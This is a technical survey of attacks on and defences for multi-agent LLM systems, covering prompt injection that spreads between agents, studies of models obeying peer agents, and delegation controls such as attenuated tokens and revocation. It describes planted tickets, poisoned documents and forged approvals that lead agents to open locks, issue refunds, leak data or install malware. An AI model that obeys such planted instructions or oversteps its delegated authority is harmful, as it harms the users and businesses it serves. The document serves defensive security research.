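Actions include messages between agents as well as tool calls. If a user asks only what a charge was for, billing escalates as soon as it asks admin to close the account, whether or not admin complies. The definition also covers harmless waste, such as an unneeded lookup. Its main difficulty is that `T(q)` is usually unknown in advance, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so software cannot simply compare each action with the set.

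They derive five ways escalation can start: a malicious user's request, a poisoned tool result, a poisoned document from a database, a message from another agent, and an untrusted agent's own tool calls. To demonstrate the fourth, they installed a third-party web-search agent alongside an agent that controlled a door lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but its hidden instructions made it ask the other agents to open the door, and the lock agent did. The lock agent also opened the door when a retrieved page misled a benign search agent.

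SEAgent records each task as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever information flows from one to another. Every tool, agent and database has labels. A tool's labels include the sensitivity of its operation and whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered". Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the graph against a list of rules.

The rule against untrusted agents blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. An unverified agent therefore cannot get such a tool to run, even by persuading a trusted agent to call it. A rule can also have the system ask the user instead of denying the call. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so it protects only against dangerous patterns that somebody anticipated.

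A similar rule blocks paths from unfiltered external content to a tool that changes something important. In the shop, it would stop a planted ticket from producing a refund through support and billing. It would also stop every legitimate refund that began with a ticket, because customers' tickets are unfiltered external content too. If the shop labelled tickets as trusted, planted requests would get through along with legitimate ones. The shop could instead require a person to approve these refunds, or write a narrower exception for small ones.

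In single-agent tests on AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against SEAgent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. On the extended InjecAgent, poisoned documents that reached IsolateGPT's planning component succeeded in up to 55% of cases.

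How much SEAgent disrupts ordinary work is less clear. In one test, it wrongly blocked only two legitimate tasks. Both had used Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a second test, with the memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. On tasks that needed two tools, however, correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

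The only evidence that SEAgent stops lateral movement is one worked example, in which it blocked the request to open the door. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks. They also ran SEAgent on simulated travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five. It completed slightly more of the travel tasks and about 11 percentage points more of the mortgage tasks than a system without it. But they skipped the labels and did not enforce the rules in those runs, so the improvement comes from other parts of the design. The runs also do not show how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block.

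### Whether models trust other agents more than people

The upper bound on a compromised agent's reach is more alarming if models readily obey other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would follow an instruction to install malicious software. The instruction came from a user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had retrieved such a document.

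| Route | Models that ran the software at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly from a user | 17 of 18 |
| In a retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 |

"At least once" is an easy threshold to meet, because each model received six versions of the instruction, with up to three runs of each. But this does not fully explain the gap, since the most effective version on the peer route worked against every model, while the most effective one on the document route worked against 77.8% of them.

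The conclusion that models inherently trust their peers is harder to accept. The second agent's only job was to carry out instructions from the first, so it may have obeyed because of its role. The first agent also passed on the command alone, whereas in the other tests the command came with pressure and odd wording that may have aroused suspicion. A fairer comparison would have a person send the same bare command to an agent with the same job.

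Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test with three models whose agents had a narrower tool that could only run a simple network check. None of them ran the software when the request came from a peer agent, because the receiving model extracted the address it needed and ignored the rest. A tool with more flexible options let the attack through on all three. The receiving agent's capabilities seem to matter at least as much as which agent sends the request.

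*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) gave ten models the same instructions through either tool metadata or a chat. With GPT-OSS 120B, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time through tool metadata and 12.2% in a chat where the model had no tools. When the chat offered the same tools, the rate rose to 36.7%. Most of the apparent difference in trust therefore came from whether the model had tools. The study did not test messages between agents, but comparisons of how much a model trusts peer agents and people can be confounded in the same way.

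El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) changed much less between conditions in *The Interlocutor Effect*. They gave four models private records and a request, and varied whether the prompt described the recipient as a person or an AI agent. When replying in plain text, the models disclosed protected data to a person in 83.3% of cases and to an agent in 94.8%. When the reply had to be in JSON, a structured format that programs often use to exchange data, the rates were 82.6% and 83.1%.

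The rates are high because the requests were designed to extract data. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human software engineer also increased disclosure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those for the agent. A technical setting may therefore explain much of the effect. A controlled follow-up on Llama 3.3 did not confirm the effect. The four models are also now old.

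Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help gaining power or taking it from somebody else, using matching versions in which the requester was either a person or a self-declared AI agent. When the requester was an agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose by 43% for control requests that did not. Doubling the odds would raise a refusal rate of 20% to about 33%.

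The prompts were single messages asking for advice, with no tools and the models' reasoning switched off. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that models might respond differently to an agent that acts through tools. A model that hesitates to advise an agent on displacing a rival may still process a refund for an agent if the request looks routine.

A compromised coordinator may be more persuasive than a compromised support agent sending the same message, because it has higher status. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied with unsafe requests more often when the requester had higher status.

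These studies show that refusal varies with the format, the role and the tools on hand, but they do not support a general rule that models trust agents more than people. An administrator therefore shouldn't count on the next agent to refuse. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested frameworks with and without explicit authorization checks between the agents. Without a separate check, every framework accepted a made-up reviewer's identity and approval, then ran a privileged tool. With the checks, the software rejected the forged requests before the tool ran. In the shop, billing's software should likewise ignore a message's claim that a manager has approved the refund and look for the approval in the shop's own records.

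### Closing paths and cleaning up

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and sorts failures into seven categories. Two of them describe what can go wrong in the shop. In a containment failure, an attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent it first reached. In a transitive authorization failure, a series of handoffs, each of which may look valid by itself, produces an effect outside the original purpose. A refund that starts with a planted ticket could involve both.

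They conclude that blocking one step does not protect the system if another route to the same effect remains. They also find that studies often fail to show that having several agents caused the harm. Of 21 evaluations in which a comparison with a single agent would have made sense, only six included one. The other 15 show that an attack worked on a group of agents, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one. An administrator needs that comparison to know whether to redesign the channels between agents or fix a single agent.

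Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 also used a fixed group of agents, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new ones. Those tests would not show how a compromised agent's reach grows on a platform that adds each newly published agent to a team.

Researchers have studied recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Even after the spread stops, planted text may survive in memories, files, credentials or agents that a compromised agent created. Restarts may not remove it either; in the AgentWorm tests, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that checked for persistence. If the shop discovers a planted ticket and shuts down its support agent, it still has to find every customer note the agent wrote after reading that ticket, and every action that billing or admin took because of those notes.

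## Delegation: limiting authority as work is passed along

The payment server accepts a refund that the billing agent issues at the support agent's request, even though support could not have made the call itself. The shop has to limit what billing may do on support's behalf. Tightening billing's permissions overall would not help much, since billing needs to issue refunds.

In delegation, one agent passes another a task and some authority to carry it out. Attenuation is the rule that this authority may shrink at each handoff but never grow. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a retrieval agent asked to summarise something should not inherit permission to write. It describes narrowing authority at each handoff as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

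*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without attenuation. A user asks an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among others) to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. Text planted in the contract tells the worker to send certain clauses to an outside address. If the worker can reach that address, it can leak them. It might also create a helper with broader access than its own, or keep using its credential after the user cancels the task. In each case, the worker has more authority than formatting requires, or keeps it too long.

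Common software does little to prevent this. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not limit delegated authority by default. MCP's July authorization rules do not narrow authority from one agent to the next either. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that limits delegated authority. Their finding is still credible, because they ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two, and none of the three is presented as an authorization system.

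The experiments on refusal showed that agents are an unreliable safeguard. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that as delegation chains get longer, each agent may pass on any request that breaks no obvious rule. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests instead.

### Recording a chain without narrowing it

OAuth already has a standard for passing authority between programs. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades a token it holds for a new one to use with another service. The new token can list the programs that handled the request in a field called `act`, with earlier ones nested inside later ones. If Maya asks support to settle a dispute and support passes the work to billing, billing's token might contain this:

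```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The payment server can see that the request came through support, but the standard does not let it refuse the refund for that reason. It must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, which is billing. Earlier actors are "informational only", though the record of them would help someone investigate a bad refund. The server that issues the new token may give it a narrower scope than the old one, but the standard does not require this.

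Several people have proposed extensions at the Internet Engineering Task Force this year. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a cryptographically verifiable record of each handoff. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) would also enforce the narrowing of authority. Each token contains a hash of its parent, and the component that decides whether to allow a call checks every link back to a trusted root. A child's operations, limits and expiry time must all fit within its parent's. If the parent token caps refunds at $500 and the child token omits the cap, the check fails, because the omission would otherwise remove the limit.

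Issuing a narrower token does not cancel the broader parent token. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposed a similar format in June, and a mailing-list reviewer, Neil, asked what would stop an agent from replaying a parent token. Asor's draft ties every token to a key that its holder must prove it has, so a copied parent token is useless without the key. The draft also recommends short lifetimes. However, an attacker who takes over the parent agent still gets all of that agent's authority. Both proposals are individual drafts, not adopted standards.

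### Bounded Agents: narrowing at every hop

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets out a fuller set of rules for narrowing. A gateway outside the model keeps a signed record of each session, including the chain of agents, what each may do, and which actions they have already taken. An agent's scope has four parts:

```
S = (R, A, D, X)

R   the resources it may reach
A   the types of action it may take
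D   the classes of data it may handle
X   the combinations of actions that are forbidden
```

When an agent delegates, the infrastructure combines that agent's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

```
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

Combining the two scopes keeps only the permissions found in both and every prohibition found in either. The models take no part in this calculation, so misleading an agent does not widen the result.

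The chain also has budgets that limit, for example, the number of hops, irreversible effects and computing cost. One budget covers "blast radius", a measure of possible damage that is scored between 0 and 1 for each resource. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in the agent's scope and its score fits within the remaining budget.

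Muruaga proves that this reach cannot grow from one hop to the next. The child's resources are intersected with the parent's, so the child cannot gain a resource the parent lacked. The child's budget ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and everything the parent has spent counts against the child's ceiling, so any resource that fits within the child's remaining budget also fit within the parent's. The same argument applies at every later hop.

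The proof assumes that a resource keeps the same score throughout the chain, that spending always carries over, and that no attacker controls the gateway. Reach can stay the same at every hop if the roles are equally broad. The gateway also has to identify delegated requests. If the billing agent treats the support agent's message as an ordinary request and uses its own standing credentials, nothing computes an intersection.

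The proof compares each agent only with the one above it, so agents that share a parent need a further rule. Suppose an orchestrator with $500 left in its refund budget gives two billing agents $500 each. If the two agents keep separate counts, they can refund $1,000 in total. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes the same point with two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so buy the same item twice. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent has left.

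### The shop under the intersection rule

The rule can be applied to the shop by treating each tool as a type of action. Suppose the shop adds an orchestrator with authority over the four support and billing tools. The orchestrator delegates a disputed charge to billing, but a planted request misleads billing into trying to delegate an account closure to admin.

| Agent | Tools its role allows | Tools it may use for this task |
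|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | `read_ticket`, `reply_to_customer`, `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` | All four |
| Billing | `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` | Both |
| Admin | `delete_account` | None |

The admin agent receives no authority to delete the account because the billing agent never had `delete_account` to pass on. The gateway would refuse the closure even if both models complied with the request. Without attenuation, the same two messages would give the attacker access to the deletion tool.

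Now suppose there is no orchestrator and support delegates to billing directly:

```
support   {read_ticket, reply_to_customer}
billing   {read_invoice, issue_refund}
in both   {}
```

Billing can neither issue the refund nor look up the charge. The rule blocks genuine requests as well as planted ones. This is a serious drawback because agents often ask another agent for help when it has permissions they lack. Attenuation works well when an agent delegates parts of a job it could do itself, but badly when the agent needs a specialist.

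*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* addresses this by having an independent authority issue a new grant, since the requester can't delegate a permission it never had. In the shop, a program could look up the ticket, confirm which customer wrote it, and let billing refund up to the disputed amount on that customer's invoice. The refund's safety then depends on that program's checks.

The orchestrator avoids the empty intersection by holding all four permissions, which makes it a more valuable target. A planted ticket could mislead it, perhaps through a report from support, into asking billing for an undeserved refund. The request would pass every intersection check because the orchestrator, unlike support, has refund authority to delegate.

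### Permissions that are harmless apart

An office assistant may need to read confidential files and also to send mail outside the company. Neither permission is a problem alone, but an assistant that has both and reads a planted instruction can mail a confidential contract to a stranger, even though each call passes its own check. The company could withdraw one permission, but then the assistant could not do the ordinary work that needs it.

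A joint rule lets the assistant keep permission both to read confidential files and to send external messages, but not use both in the same session. In Muruaga's design, the forbidden set `X` would contain the pair "read confidential" and "send externally". Once an agent has read a confidential file, the gateway refuses any external message for the rest of the session. The history covers the whole chain, so agents cannot avoid the rule by having one read the file and another send the message. Agents further down the chain cannot drop the rule either, because prohibitions accumulate.

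An attacker may still avoid every forbidden pair by using more steps. For example, an agent could read a file, write its contents elsewhere, and then send them through an internal channel. Muruaga's software can therefore also forbid sequences of three or more actions in a given order.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, under three conditions:

1. Each forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list.
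2. The gateway admits one action at a time. Otherwise, it might approve a read and a send together, before either appears in the history.
3. The list does not change during the session.

The first condition is the hard one to meet, because whoever wrote the list must have thought of every dangerous pair. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, the full list stopped all data theft. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of attempted thefts succeeded.

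Joint rules can also block useful work. Suppose the shop classifies invoices as confidential and replies to customers as external. Billing could then read an invoice, but support could not tell the customer what the charge was for. The design allows a task declared in advance to be exempt from the ban on a particular pair, but the ban then gives no protection for that task.

### Results for Bounded Agents

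Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 instances, some of which overlap. For the main security test, the software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model. This is a good way to test access control because the result does not depend on how easily the model is fooled, but it does not cover an attacker who adapts over many turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

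| Attack | No defence | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| AgentDojo: destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Forbidden combinations account for most of the zeros. The reductions in manipulation and destruction came from a separate check that compares each action with the task declared at the start. That check fails when the attack and the task involve the same type of action. If the user asks for a calendar entry, for instance, the gateway cannot distinguish the requested entry from the attacker's. This failure accounts for 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, and a missing pair accounts for the other four.

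The 60.4% of attacks that need only one action, which the agent is allowed to take, matter most for the shop. An undeserved $400 refund is one such attack, and Muruaga leaves it to other controls, such as checks on a call's arguments.

The design also made agents less useful. When the gateway refused every request that needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was largest in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%, and only 4 points in travel. When a simulated person approved those requests instead, the overall rate fell by 8.6 points. Real approvers would be slower and would make mistakes.

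These figures are weak evidence about delegation, because AgentDojo and InjecAgent each test a single agent. Progent, a system that checks individual tool calls against written policies, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison on AgentDojo, with similar usefulness. The evidence on delegation chains comes from 99 scenarios of two to eight hops, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga designed them, so they mainly show that the software follows its specification. The history also resets with each session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in another without being stopped.

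### Mistakes at the top and public outlets

Narrowing preserves any mistakes in the first grant. DelegateGuard uses a similar rule, and its grants also specify a purpose and a list of permitted destinations. It blocked all 45 test attacks when the first grant was tightly written. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the enforcement code was unchanged.

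A narrow grant of authority may still include a destination that outsiders can read. In one of the test workflows, a worker reviews code and posts comments in a public repository. The worker knows about an unpublished vulnerability and could put the details in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores a message's content and volume cannot block this leak without also blocking harmless comments, because it cannot distinguish between them.

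In tests of complete workflows, DelegateGuard reduced the leak rate from 73% to 20%, and all the remaining leaks came through the public comments. A monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of control but have not yet done so. In the shop, `reply_to_customer` is an outlet like the public comments. Support has to use it all day, and a limit on delegation cannot block answers that contain another customer's address without also blocking helpful ones.

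### AGENTCAP: messages that carry no authority

*AGENTCAP* separates communication from delegation, so sending an agent a message "does not imply authority". A support agent can tell a billing agent about a disputed charge, but the billing agent can act only with its own tokens.

An agent may also delegate a token it holds, but only within the same session and to a type of agent that the policy names. The new token must be for the same action and resource. It cannot allow more uses or have a longer lifetime than the original, and it must allow fewer further handoffs. The support agent could therefore delegate permission to read a ticket, but it could not turn that token into permission to issue a refund. Before each call, the gateway verifies the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued.

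This avoids the empty intersection, since billing can request a refund token from the policy engine without inheriting one from support. The engine must then detect bad requests. One of its checks rejects a protected argument, such as a payment's recipient, if the value appears only in untrusted text. That could stop a ticket from directing money to a stranger's account, but not an undeserved refund to the customer's usual card, because the shop's own records contain that card.

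On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP lowered the success rate of attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion rates on tasks without an attack fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. These results are not directly comparable with Muruaga's, because the attacker in AgentDojo had to persuade the model. In separate scenarios built to test delegation, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen a token or reuse it in an unrelated session. Nine attempts is a small sample, and the evaluation did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

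Each time AGENTCAP denies an agent's request, it also lowers that agent's trust score. By default, it sandboxes the agent after three denials in a row. This would contain a misled agent quickly, but a customer who can provoke three denials might be able to shut down billing for everyone.

### Withdrawing a grant that others still rely on

Delegated authority also has to end, for instance when Maya cancels a task. DelegateGuard then revokes the task's grant and every grant derived from it, so a worker that becomes active after the cancellation no longer has permission. But revoking all downstream grants can cause damage when several agents rely on the same agent.

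Suppose the orchestrator and a new subscriptions agent each authorize billing to read invoices, and billing authorizes an accounting agent at another company:

```
shop → orchestrator  → billing → accounting
shop → subscriptions → billing
```

If the shop withdraws only the orchestrator's grant to billing, billing and accounting should keep their access because the subscriptions agent still authorizes them. A cascade that revokes billing and everything after it would cut off both. Without the subscriptions agent, both should lose access, but a revocation limited to the shop's own systems would miss accounting.

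Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority:

```
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G          the graph of grants
e          the grant being withdrawn
reach(G)   the agents with at least one valid path from the root
```

An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn grant. The software has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the shop withdraws both grants to billing, each withdrawal considered alone removes nobody, since the other grant still seems to be in place, so software that processed them separately and merged the results would leave billing authorized. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of batches. The error would be most harmful during a security incident, when an administrator is likely to withdraw many grants at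 once.

Liu and colleagues replayed 320 withdrawals of authority from LangGraph workflows in which a shared agent had another valid grant. VERA kept the agent authorized every time, and the cascade revoked it every time. Both results follow from the definitions of the two methods, and many of the runs were repeats. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent authorized by more than one other agent. Sharing was therefore common in these workflows, although the researchers built them for the test.

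Under VERA, any one valid path is enough. This would be wrong if the shop required both the orchestrator and the subscriptions agent to approve billing's access. It could also let cancelled work continue, because the subscriptions agent's grant may cover a lookup that billing still has queued for the orchestrator's cancelled task. One remedy is to issue a separate grant for each task, as DelegateGuard's design allows. Cancelling one task then doesn't affect the others, but there are more grants to track.

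Revocation takes effect only once the server that checks calls has been notified, and VERA leaves that notification to other software. Under OAuth token exchange, revoking the original token does not automatically revoke tokens obtained with it. In Asor's draft, a server that checks tokens offline may accept a revoked one until it downloads the latest revocation list. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants and online checks for high-risk operations. For example, the shop might let the billing agent read invoices with a token that lasts an hour, but have the payment server confirm that a grant is still valid before each refund.
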